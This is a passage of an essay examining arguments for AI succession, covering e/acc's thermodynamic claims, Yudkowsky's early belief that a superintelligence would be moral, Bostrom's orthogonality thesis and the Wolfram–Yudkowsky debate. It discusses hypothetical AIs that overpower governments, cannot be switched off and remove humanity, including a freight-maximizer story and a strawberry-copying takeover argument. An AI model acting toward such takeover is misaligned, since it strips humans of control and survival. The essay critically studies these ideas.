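If the universe did favour entropy, it would favour black holes, which account for vastly more of it than stars or living things. In the discussion under the post, its author imagines a civilization that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and, to save a nearby inhabited system, stops two black holes from merging. The author estimates that this prevents more entropy than the civilization produces in three trillion years. The number depends on the galaxy's assumed brightness, but it is hard to get it below tens of billions of years.

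Another commenter replied that these examples might be unfairly chosen, and that the theory requires only that the balance tips towards organized structures in some systems. That is a reasonable defence of England, who was asking how life might begin. It doesn't help the *Notes*, whose argument requires the tendency to hold for civilizations and the whole future of the universe.

### From a tendency to a duty

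Suppose the physics were right anyway. The argument in the *Notes* then runs roughly as follows:

1. Life arose because matter under a flow of energy reorganizes itself to capture more of that energy and dissipate it.
2. Evolution and intelligence are further stages of the same process, since clever organisms find more resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
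4. People should help this process to accelerate, and should not try to slow it down or control it from above.
5. Intelligence doesn't need to be biological, so there is no special reason to keep it in human form.

The first three steps are claims about what happens, and the fourth is a claim about what people should do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from "is" to "ought" in this way without explaining how. Facts support a conclusion about what to do only when combined with some claim about what is good.

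The *Notes* describe e/acc's aim as following the "will of the universe". One reader responded with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her nitrogen and phosphorus to return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about the chemistry, you would still want a doctor who would treat her.

One way to complete the argument is to add the premise that whatever the universe favours is good. That premise would also make cancer good, along with throwing the Earth into a black hole, and I doubt that many accelerationists believe this.

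A much more attractive premise is that life, intelligence and consciousness are good, so it is better to have more of them. The *Notes* hint at this when they call life and intelligence a very special state of matter and speak of carrying the "light of consciousness" to the stars. Daniel Faggella's talk of carrying a flame is similar. But someone who holds this value doesn't need thermodynamics to justify it. If physicists found that the universe strongly favours lifeless matter, that person would have even more reason to protect intelligence, while someone who really followed the will of the universe would have to promote lifeless matter instead.

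The *Notes* also use Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology, to argue for free markets. As they state it, a population's average fitness changes faster when its members vary more in fitness. They conclude that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. But fitness in biology means success at leaving descendants, so an increase in fitness isn't necessarily progress. A more varied population of plague bacteria, for example, can get fitter faster. There may be good reasons to distrust regulators, and the *Notes* give some, such as how little anyone at the top can know about a complicated economy. Like Sutton's political argument, those reasons don't depend on successionist values.

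The fifth step relies on a forecast to settle the largest question about value, which is whether the successors will be conscious. The *Notes* say there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, which have no experiences, because conscious minds will outcompete them. If so, a future that belongs to the fittest machines will at least contain someone to enjoy it. But England's equations don't include consciousness, and it is easy to imagine that a machine that used no resources on having experiences would have the advantage.

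A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post about Verdon, called this passage a central crux and rejected the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness. Judging by the *Notes*, the commenter seems right, because someone who didn't care about zombies would have no reason to reassure anyone about them. If Verdon does care, evidence that unconscious machines would win ought to worry him a great deal.

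### When resistance is futile

Defenders of e/acc often answer the is-ought objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes an e/acc manifesto as saying that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped".

The defender has replied that the outcome will happen, which doesn't answer the objector's question of why it would be good. Inevitability is no better a reason to celebrate here than it was in Sutton's argument.

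The reply also makes the movement hard to explain. If regulators can't stop the process, there is little reason to campaign for it or to fight them, and the same problem applies to Sutton's opposition to central control. The LessWrong post on dissipative adaptation compares this to being thrown out of an aeroplane, when you can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people do have a choice to make about AI, the thermodynamic tendency can't be that strong.

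A defender could make the weaker claim that people can delay the process but not prevent it. Whether delay is worthwhile would then depend on what people would do with the time. Twenty more years might be enough to find out whether the machines are conscious. But people would also spend those years without whatever cures the machines might have found, and that loss is a better argument for speed than thermodynamics.

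Some accelerationists try to close the gap between "is" and "ought" by applying evolution to morality. They argue that cultures compete and that the values that survive will be those that help the cultures holding them grow, so in the long run what people think they ought to do will match what the universe favours. But this too is only a forecast of which values people will hold. Slavery would still be wrong even if slave-owning societies had outgrown all the others and most people alive today approved of it.

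### What e/acc says about human survival

The *Notes* say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that some members, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists, but they never say that humans should die out. The *Notes* compare people who want the future to stay human to those who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every species among our ancestors had feared its own evolutionary forks, we wouldn't exist.

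These remarks clearly welcome non-human successors but leave open what happens to us. Machines could settle the galaxy while humans continued to live on Earth. In the discussion of Verdon's views in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one commenter thought that a tweet of his implied some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction. Another noted that Verdon would call living on as a computer upload posthuman, while other people would call it transhuman. On this reading, much of the hostility to him could come from confusion over words.

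The evolutionary comparison is less reassuring than it may have been meant to be. Many of the species that ours forked away from no longer exist. We wouldn't be here if they had all prevented forks, and we are glad to be here, but that doesn't show that they would have had any reason to be glad.

The New Atlantis reports that Verdon and Bayeslord have also repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, and quotes Bayeslord as saying "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". It also quotes an anonymous accelerationist who urges readers to build families as well as spaceships. These statements are good evidence against the idea that every accelerationist wants humanity gone. They don't settle what the founders would want if human welfare and the growth of intelligence conflicted. A successionist could also support reliability engineering, because AI that replaced humanity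 would still need to work reliably.

Grimes told the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and should be careful how they expressed themselves. She seems to have thought much of the disagreement was about rhetoric. Some of it probably was, but it is hard to say you have no allegiance to biological life without alarming people who want to remain biological.

Verdon doesn't require followers to accept the physics or the post-humanism. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that he calls e/acc a framework people can fork, as programmers copy a project and take it in a new direction. The newsletter endorses aligning ourselves with the will of the universe, but suggests that we will need new physics to understand how life and consciousness arise, and calls for humans to spread through the solar system this century. One reader who liked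 most of the movement's goals rejected the label because he considered it utilitarian. So you can infer very little from "e/acc" in someone's profile about whether they would mind human extinction.

### Marc Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known document associated with accelerationism is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints" and shares their enthusiasm for markets and hostility to slowing AI down.

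Andreessen's values are quite different from those in the *Notes*. He says that the combined machine of technology and markets is pro-human and works for us. He wants intelligent machines to make people more capable, and he wants the human population to grow to perhaps 50 billion on Earth and then spread to new planets. He argues that slowing AI will lead to human deaths that AI could have prevented.

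Earlier that year, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, on the grounds that it is not alive and doesn't want anything. This is a factual claim, so if someone convinced him that it was false, and that AI companies were about to build systems that would take the planet from us, his values would give him a strong reason to stop them. Verdon could accept the same forecast and, going by the *Notes*, might see the takeover as the next fork in evolution.

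### Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy

Verdon defended his views at length in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and thinks that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate in early 2024.

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* reports that Verdon avoided the question for some time and then agreed that perhaps some should be. Its writer was closer to Verdon than to Leahy on policy, but still found the first hour of the debate insufferable.

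This was a small concession, since almost everyone would ban something, but it doesn't fit well with the *Notes*. If growth is the goal and markets are the best judge of a new technology, then a ban needs some other reason. The obvious one is that some technologies would kill too many people. Once Verdon accepts that reason, he can't reject a limit on AI just because it is a limit. He has to argue that AI is less dangerous than Leahy thinks, or that the limit would do more harm than the AI.

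Verdon's main arguments in the debate were of the second kind, about how institutions behave. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, he emphasized growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation and central control. Andreessen could have made the same arguments.

The two did argue about values. The Machine Learning Street Talk chapter list has a ten-minute section called "Is vs ought" before the one on AI, and a later section of about 15 minutes on morality and value. Institutions and regulation got 36 minutes. One chapter is about whether people should publish the designs of F-16 fighter jets. This is a good test for anyone who believes in open technology, because they have to say what they would keep secret even if they had no worries about AI.

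A reader commenting on another account of the evening, *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, objected to favouring the "entities that are most inclined towards growth". The reader wrote that such an entity is usually called cancer and tends to kill its host. The reader also thought that Leahy's manner had not helped AI safety.

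## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early view and the belief that a smarter mind would be morally right

Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known opponent of building superintelligence. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he proposed a treaty in an online debate in January 2026 under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that didn't comply. In the late 1990s, however, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and was willing to accept human extinction if a superintelligence judged it right.

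Sutton doubts that there are universal values, and the founders of e/acc look to nature for guidance. The young Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it. In 2008 he published a series of essays about what had misled him, including an assumption he hadn't known he was making.

### What he expected a superintelligence to do

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced an essay about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours first exist. The essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

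He explained why on the Extropians mailing list, where early transhumanists argued about future technology. He called superintelligences "Powers", after a novel by Vernor Vinge. In the message *Re: Survival ethic*, he predicted that they would share one ethical system and never argue, because the correct side would always be obvious to them. The next month, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, he wrote that if our lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it. If our lives have none, he wrote, his ethical position was roughly "I don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that our lives do have meaning, so he expected the Powers to spare us.

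Yudkowsky's confidence that the Powers would be ethical also affected what he thought was safe. When someone suggested permanently fixing certain values in a new Power, he replied in capital letters that this was the greatest known danger to humanity, and that nuclear war wasn't worth mentioning beside it. He thought the Powers would be ethical only if they could override the goals people had given them, so a built-in rule such as one of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics might stop them from doing the right thing. He therefore wanted an AI's makers to leave values out, whereas people who doubt that an AI will discover morality for itself usually want good values built in.

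By 1998 he was less optimistic. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had predicted ethical Powers with no idea what "ethical" meant, and had not realized that the ultimate good might involve using humanity for its atoms. He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider us valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, but still wanted to go ahead.

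Yudkowsky was most explicit in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), where he imagined somehow knowing that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including him. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and wrote that it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He greatly preferred a future in which every human being could go on growing forever, and he hoped that his four grandparents would live to see it.

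Yudkowsky had other reasons to hurry. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short war that would engulf the planet, and he pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. Someone could accept both points without thinking that superintelligence would be moral. But he also wrote that a superintelligence, unlike a superweapon, could have a conscience, so even his argument about the war depended partly on his view of intelligence.

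### An argument meant to work even if life has no meaning

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument he had made in 1997. Either life has meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or every outcome has a value of zero. In the second case it makes no difference what anyone does. In symbols, which he doesn't use,

D = p × M + (1 − p) × 0

where D is how much better it is to build a superintelligence than not to, p is the probability that life has meaning, and M is how much better building it is if life does have meaning. As long as p is above zero, D is positive whenever M is. He thought M was positive because humans had failed for thousands of years to find out what life means, and a superintelligence could do it for us.

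In January 1999, Yudkowsky called his philosophy "Externalism". Its first rule, as given in *Re: Subjective Morality*, is that morality is a reality outside us and that questions of right and wrong are questions of true and false. In the same discussion, he defended acting as if morality were objective without necessarily believing it, so he didn't need to be certain of moral realism.

The argument also implied that no amount of killing by a superintelligence could count against building one. By this reasoning, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity is right, in which case nobody should object, or that nothing is right, in which case building the superintelligence isn't wrong.

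Dan Fabulich identified a gap in Yudkowsky's argument in March 1999. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he pointed out that some things might have value to one particular person and to nobody else. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the AI might assign this a positive value and he might assign it a negative one, and both would be correct. He would then have good reason not to support building the AI.

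His objection adds a term to the calculation:

D = p × M + q × S

Here q is the probability that value is relative to each agent, and S is how much better or worse building the AI would be by the standards of the person deciding. Suppose p is 0.2, M is 100, q is 0.5 and S is −100. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that nothing matters to anyone, which still adds nothing to D, but D is now 20 − 50, or −30. These numbers are invented, and it isn't obvious that anyone can measure objective and personal value on the same scale. But Yudkowsky could no longer ignore the possibility that he was wrong about objective morality.

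The next day, in the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that with enough superintelligence, people would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with. But he allowed that the Powers might be sensitive to their initial conditions.

### How he changed his mind

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's own doubt began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. This is much like Fabulich's thought, though he doesn't mention Fabulich. His easy answer was that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support a different one. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would presumably rather not die whatever the truth about morality. He didn't want Atkins to regret helping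 him.

Yudkowsky therefore started to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give an AI in case it found no objective one. He considered this a minor repair to an otherwise perfect theory. But to write a morality into an AI, he had to think about what the program would do. He credits this work with changing his mind and says his reasons for starting it didn't matter.

The change took years. In the *Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, he still thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, though he no longer knew whether that included kindness and love. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the end of the change to 2003.

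He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science fiction story he never finished finally convinced him. It involved a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, along with whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. The effect wasn't intelligent and hadn't evolved, so it gave him a third thing to compare with human intelligence and natural selection, which he was used to contrasting. All three limit the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

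An optimizer of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. If you change the ranking, the system will pursue a different outcome just as effectively, without needing to assess whether that outcome is worth pursuing.

Yudkowsky then realized that his 1997 design would have pointlessly wiped out humanity while turning everything it could reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably an AI tasked with finding the meaning of life would have kept collecting resources that might be useful for whatever the meaning turned out to be, even if there wasn't one.

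Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how minds work. He didn't care more about people than before, since he had always preferred them to live. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says he had thought of "should" as something that compels action, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He hadn't thought to state this assumption at the time. Once he gave it up, he could no longer infer that if a superintelligence killed everyone, it was right to do so.

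Yudkowsky warns that his memory is unreliable and that he can't bear to read his old work. The 2008 essays make his younger self sound a little surer than he was. In 1998 he gave a "moderate" probability to life being meaningless, in which case he expected a superintelligence to stop. But this doubt didn't affect what he did, because his calculation had excluded that possibility. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essays appeared, he said he had adopted an attitude of scientific modesty while in effect staking everything on one possibility.

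### The convergence argument

Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds will arrive at the same correct morality and act on it. As an argument for accepting replacement, it runs:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them.
3. A mind that knows what is right is moved to do it, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals.
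4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind will act rightly.
5. So if such a mind replaces us, it is right to do so.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But if a superintelligence did start killing everyone, someone who accepted the premises would take this as evidence that killing everyone is right. It seems much more reasonable to take it as evidence that one of the premises is false.

The history of human mistakes supports the premise that an intelligent mind will discover moral truths. Clever and well-meaning people once defended slavery, and it would be surprising if we had stopped making mistakes that serious. Yudkowsky argued in the *Principles* that every argument we make today was once beyond anyone's ability to invent, so we should expect smarter minds to have arguments that we can't invent.

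One commenter on the 2008 essays had argued for Yudkowsky's early view himself in 1994. He later came to think that an AI searching for objective morality could recognize the right answer only if its programmer had specified what counts as success, as in any other search. He thought people seem able to look for things they can't define because they have preferences they can't fully articulate. An AI would have to get such preferences from somewhere.

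In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky gives an argument that he thinks might have shaken his teenage self. He asks whether there could be a kind of rightness that humans don't perceive, don't want to perceive, and would see no appealing argument for adopting. If a superintelligence said it was right to kill everyone, and no human could see any reason in favour of doing so however patiently the AI explained, it is hard to know what "right" would mean.

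In 2000 Yudkowsky suggested that if somebody enhanced us enough to understand the issues, we would agree with the superintelligences and commit suicide. But an operation that made people stop caring about their lives would also make them agree. We would need some way to tell whether the enhanced people had learned a moral truth or acquired a new preference.

### Does knowing what is right make you want to do it?

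Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. If a man says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without any reluctance, an internalist will doubt that he believes it. A motivational externalist thinks he might believe it and not care, because caring about morality is a separate desire that some people lack. Yudkowsky used "Externalism" for an unrelated view, and his third premise is a strong form of motivational internalism.

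The philosopher Michael Smith defended a version of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He pointed out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. If you persuade someone that it would be right to vote for the other party, they will usually then want to. The philosopher David Brink appealed to the amoralist as a counterexample, someone who knows what morality requires but sees no reason to do it. Depression is another difficulty, since a depressed woman can believe that she ought to visit a sick friend but feel no inclination to get up. Smith therefore claimed only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational.

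The convergence argument works only if moral beliefs motivate strongly enough to outweigh other motives. A smoker who thinks he ought to stop for his children's sake may have some motivation to stop and still light another cigarette. Similarly, an AI that had some moral motivation not to kill people might still kill them.

Internalism can also be true without helping the argument. If being motivated is part of what it means to make a moral judgement, an AI that isn't motivated hasn't made one. But it could still know everything that humans know about suffering, predict exactly which actions we would call wrong, and get full marks in an ethics exam. An internalist would only deny that it had moral beliefs. To rule out such an AI, a defender of convergence has to show that anything that understands all the facts must also make the moral judgement.

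Nick Bostrom had raised this difficulty on the mailing list in December 1998, in an exchange that Yudkowsky answered on 6 December. Bostrom said he wasn't at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He wanted people to build particular values into an AI, which Yudkowsky called exactly the wrong answer. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by words like "good" and how we intended to apply them, but that we would still have something to define. He already distinguished between understanding our morality and having it as a goal.

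### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom developed this idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), where he named it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things.

He gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi, or to maximize the number of paperclips. Such goals seem absurd to us, but they would be easier to give an AI than human values because they are much simpler to write down. To get good at any of them, the AI would need to understand the world, and perhaps human psychology, without ever finding the goal absurd.

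The thesis is close to Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom says it doesn't depend on that view and is compatible with moral realism. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them, as internalists believe. An AI might still be flawless at choosing means to its ends but lack some other ability that full comprehension requires. So moral realists, including internalists, can accept that a superintelligence might behave appallingly.

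The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that AIs are likely to be hostile. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom said there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence that had serving humanity as its overriding goal and no desire to rebel.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point on Econlib (2016) in reply to Yudkowsky, whose argument for AI risk began with the premise that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan said that humans aren't automatically nice either. He thought the argument should begin with the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible mainly because governments would build some like that on purpose. He was right that Yudkowsky's premise isn't enough. The young Yudkowsky had relied on a guarantee that AIs would be good. The orthogonality thesis removes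 that guarantee, but anyone who thinks AIs will be bad still needs evidence about how they get their goals.

### What a believer in convergence can say

Bostrom's definition of intelligence may be too narrow. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in the journal *Ratio* in 2021 that "intelligence" has two meanings in the case for existential risk from AI. An AI needs general intelligence to outwit humanity, but an AI that pursues paperclips without questioning that goal has only instrumental intelligence. They ask why an AI that can think about everything else couldn't also think about whether its goals are worth having.

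Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays supports the belief that a smarter mind would be morally right. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. He makes no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, yet most people think there is something irrational about what he wants. If goals can be irrational, perhaps a supremely rational mind wouldn't have absurd ones.

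But an AI that thinks about its goals needs some standard to judge them by. If it uses the goals it already has, it will normally want to keep them. Yudkowsky now holds that self-improving minds tend to keep the motives they start with, and has given the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. An AI could judge its goals by reason instead, but only if it cared about being reasonable in Parfit's sense, and it could be good at making paperclips without caring about that.

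Yudkowsky argued in *Singularity Analysis* that arbitrary goals would disappear as a mind got smarter, because truths are more stable than lies. He gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which rational goals are certain to win, and thought it was wishful thinking to expect your future self to still enjoy chocolate. The argument works for goals that depend on false beliefs, such as wanting to please a god who doesn't exist. But liking chocolate isn't a belief, so you can learn exactly why evolution gave us a taste for sugar and still like chocolate as much as before. Similarly, an AI can want paperclips without believing that they are good.

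Steve Petersen makes a better version of this argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). Human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in advance, so an AI with goals this complicated will have to learn them. He argues that the AI has to reason about its final goals to learn them, and that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning might therefore turn out to be ethical without anyone planning it.

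This is more persuasive than the claim that every possible mind will converge, because it is about the kind of AI people might build. An AI that was still working out what it wanted would at least have some reason to listen to a moral argument. But its conclusions might depend on where it started, as Yudkowsky allowed in 1999. Seeing that my goals resemble yours also doesn't oblige me to adopt yours, just as a chess player who understands that her opponent wants to win doesn't have to help him.

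Peter Singer, the utilitarian who popularized the word "speciesism", has also suggested that convergence is possible. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), he wrote that if better reasoners are better at taking an impartial view, there is some reason to think that superintelligent beings would do the most good they could. If he is right, the outcome still may not be good for us, because an impartial utilitarian AI might accept Derek Shiller's argument for replacing us and might want to do it sooner than Shiller does.

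Phil Goetz defended objective morality on different grounds in the Overcoming Bias comments. By then Yudkowsky wanted an AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want if we knew more and thought better. Goetz objected that this would make permanent whatever is wrong with our deepest values. Yudkowsky thought Goetz was still looking for a mysterious essence of rightness. Goetz's worry is still reasonable, since people who locked in the values of 1700 would have locked in some terrible ones. It is a reason to leave an AI's values open to correction, but it doesn't show that the AI would correct them itself.

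### Two advisers and a shipping company

Suppose a shipping company is about to switch on an AI and has asked Ruth and Tom for advice. The company has given it the goal of moving as much freight as possible. Ruth and Tom agree that the AI will soon be able to overpower every government on Earth, and that nobody will then be able to switch it off. They are both moral realists and expect it to understand ethics better than any philosopher.

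Ruth thinks moral knowledge motivates any mind that has it. She expects the AI to abandon its goal once it sees how little freight matters, so she advises the company to go ahead. She also wants to remove a built-in rule against harming humans, in case it stops the AI from doing the right thing in a situation the programmers didn't foresee. Tom thinks the AI could write the best book on ethics ever published and still care only about freight. He wants to keep the rule and delay the launch until somebody can show that it works.

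The company takes Ruth's advice. A year later the AI announces that it is going to remove the human race, and Ruth and Tom are both horrified. Ruth reasons that a mind that understands ethics so deeply wouldn't do this unless it was right, so her horror must be a mistake, like a child's horror at an injection. Tom reasons that the AI is doing it because people take up space where it could put containers.

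More evidence about the AI's power wouldn't have helped them agree, because they never disagreed about that. They also cared equally about humanity. Evidence from weaker AIs might have helped a little, if some had reasoned well about ethics and then ignored their own conclusions. But Ruth could have answered that those AIs weren't intelligent enough yet, and kept saying so until it was too late.

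After the announcement, Ruth might seem to place little value on human life. Tom could check by asking her to suppose that the AI knew it was wrong to kill everyone and did it anyway. If she said this would be terrible, she was willing to accept extinction only because of her beliefs about moral knowledge. If she said the AI would still deserve the planet because it is smarter, she has a successionist value that never depended on the AI being moral.

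### Moral realism without successionism, and successionism without moral realism

Moral realism doesn't commit anyone to successionism. Most people who believe in moral truths would rank the wrongness of killing eight billion people near the top. A realist may also think an AI will miss the truth, for instance because nothing can understand what is bad about pain without being able to feel it. Or, like Tom, a realist may think an AI will know the truth and ignore it.

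Successionism also doesn't require moral realism. Someone who thinks that all values are a matter of preference can prefer a universe full of brilliant machines to one full of people. Such a person can't say that people who disagree are mistaken, but can hold the preference anyway. The realist's view is in one way easier to argue with, because it could turn out to be false by the realist's own standards.

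The Mindplex report says that the future belongs to superintelligence and that we should think of AIs as our mind children. Its writer, who describes himself as firmly in the "pro-AI camp", doesn't expect AIs to converge with us on a single morality. He thinks there will always be some misalignment between sentient beings, and that this may help drive progress. He hopes for peaceful coexistence, not human extinction, but his enthusiasm for AIs doesn't depend on their being morally right.

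Yudkowsky continued to write about right and wrong after he gave up his early view. In *The Meaning of Right* he tries to explain what we are doing when we call something right. He and his co-author write on their book's website that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. In a reply about the values of beings other than humans, they say that it matters whether people alive now are killed and also what happens afterwards, and that backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best option on both counts.

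## Three exchanges in which the value question surfaced midway

When Yudkowsky argues about what a superintelligence would do, he can usually assume that the other person doesn't want it to kill everyone. In November 2024 he talked for more than four hours with Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica. About 20 minutes in, they turned to whether human minds matter more than whatever might succeed them. The following summer, the investor Peter Thiel struggled with a similar question in a newspaper interview. A few weeks later, an engineer at Musk's AI company xAI lost his job, he said, because of what he had posted on the subject.

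### Wolfram asks what "bad" means

The chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) shows roughly when the subject changed.

| Starts at | Subject | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 0:06:46 | Limits on predicting what computers will do | Forecast |
| 0:20:09 | Existential risk and species succession | Both |
| 0:23:28 | Consciousness and preserving value in AI | Mostly valuation |
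| 0:33:24 | The moral value of human consciousness and of computation | Valuation |
| 1:11:29 | Whether ethics and mathematics have universal truths | Theory behind the valuation |
| 3:02:18 | What AIs optimize for and whether it endangers humans | Forecast |
| 3:34:00 | Changing AI goals and extinction | Forecast |

Wolfram's work helps explain why he would raise the question. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. By this measure, a brain is no more sophisticated than turbulent water. Someone who believes this can't say that people matter because their computation is uniquely advanced, and may well wonder what would be lost if other computation replaced them.

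But Wolfram's principle doesn't support favouring AI either. If turbulent water already performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's, replacing people with machines wouldn't make the universe's computation any more sophisticated. At most, the principle suggests that sophistication is the wrong thing to value, since a storm's computations might be as complex as a child's even though a storm can't be frightened.

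In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky had explained what he thinks would be lost. He imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it fills the universe with one excellent experience, replayed until the end of time. He argued that a successor could inherit nearly everything we care about and still waste the future because of one omission. A successor wouldn't have to be human to avoid this, but somebody would have to get a lot of details right, and he thinks almost nobody is on course to do that.

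In the conversation, Yudkowsky seems to have wanted a much smaller concession. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account on LessWrong, describes him as frustrated that Wolfram wouldn't just agree that everyone dying is bad, so that they could work out whether it would happen. Whenever Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram asked what "bad" really is. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky complained towards the end that it was like reporting a forest fire and being asked to define fire first.

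One of Wolfram's detours had a similar effect. He argued that an AI might understand physics in a way that is completely alien to us but still valid. A mind that thinks a million times faster than ours might not divide the world into objects in space. The listener agreed, but thought we could still describe what the AI does in our own terms and ask whether we survive it. The same answer works for values. People don't need a standard that every possible mind would accept to say that they and their children would rather live.

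MIRI (2025), the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, noted that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. He means that "risk" understates how likely the disaster is. But the comparison also assumes that the outcome would be bad. Unlike an asteroid, an AI might leave behind a civilization that somebody might prefer to ours, so Yudkowsky has to defend that assumption for AI, though nobody would ask him to defend it for an asteroid.

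Yudkowsky and Wolfram eventually returned to the forecast. The discussion of consciousness and brain emulation ended at about 55 minutes, and extinction did not appear in a chapter title again for more than two hours. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the two managed "to find one another" by the fourth hour. The LessWrong listener thought Wolfram's questions had become relevant in the second hour.

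By then they were discussing a question that evidence could help answer. Wolfram accepted that training will probably leave an AI with at least one goal its makers didn't intend, but he doubted that an arbitrary goal is, on average, lethal. According to the listener, Wolfram's intuition was that AI goals might be like mollusc shells, which come in nearly every possible shape and all end up fitting in somewhere.

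Yudkowsky thinks almost any goal becomes dangerous if a capable enough mind pursues it. Commenters on the listener's post tested this on one of his examples, an AI that has to make a copy of a strawberry identical down to its cells. One of them argued that this would need decades of new technology, so the AI would want to make sure a nuclear war didn't interrupt the work. The listener suggested that it could just disable the weapons, which would be easier than taking over the world. But governments could repair their weapons, or make new ones from stockpiled uranium within months. The commenter concluded that the AI would need about as much power to reliably rule out nuclear war as to take over.

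That argument may be wrong, but finding the mistake doesn't require settling the worth of human consciousness. If Wolfram mainly doubted whether machines would behave this way, then he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about a forecast. Machine Learning Street Talk summarizes the disagreement the same way, saying Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. New Savanna mentions that Wolfram has long been used to computers smarter than he is, and regards the universe as smarter too, which may explain why he was calm. Yudkowsky would answer that the universe isn't trying to achieve anything, and so has no reason to remove people who get in its way.

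It is unclear how much Wolfram would mind if Yudkowsky were right. Someone can ask what "bad" means and still believe extinction would be bad, just as someone can be certain that torture is wrong without having a theory of wrongness. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought Wolfram was trying to reassure himself that AI won't kill his four children. This commenter guessed that there was a 20% chance Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months, and an 88% chance he would side with the opponents if forced to choose after calm reflection. Others heard the same questions and thought he was being obtuse. Nobody in the discussion called him a successionist.

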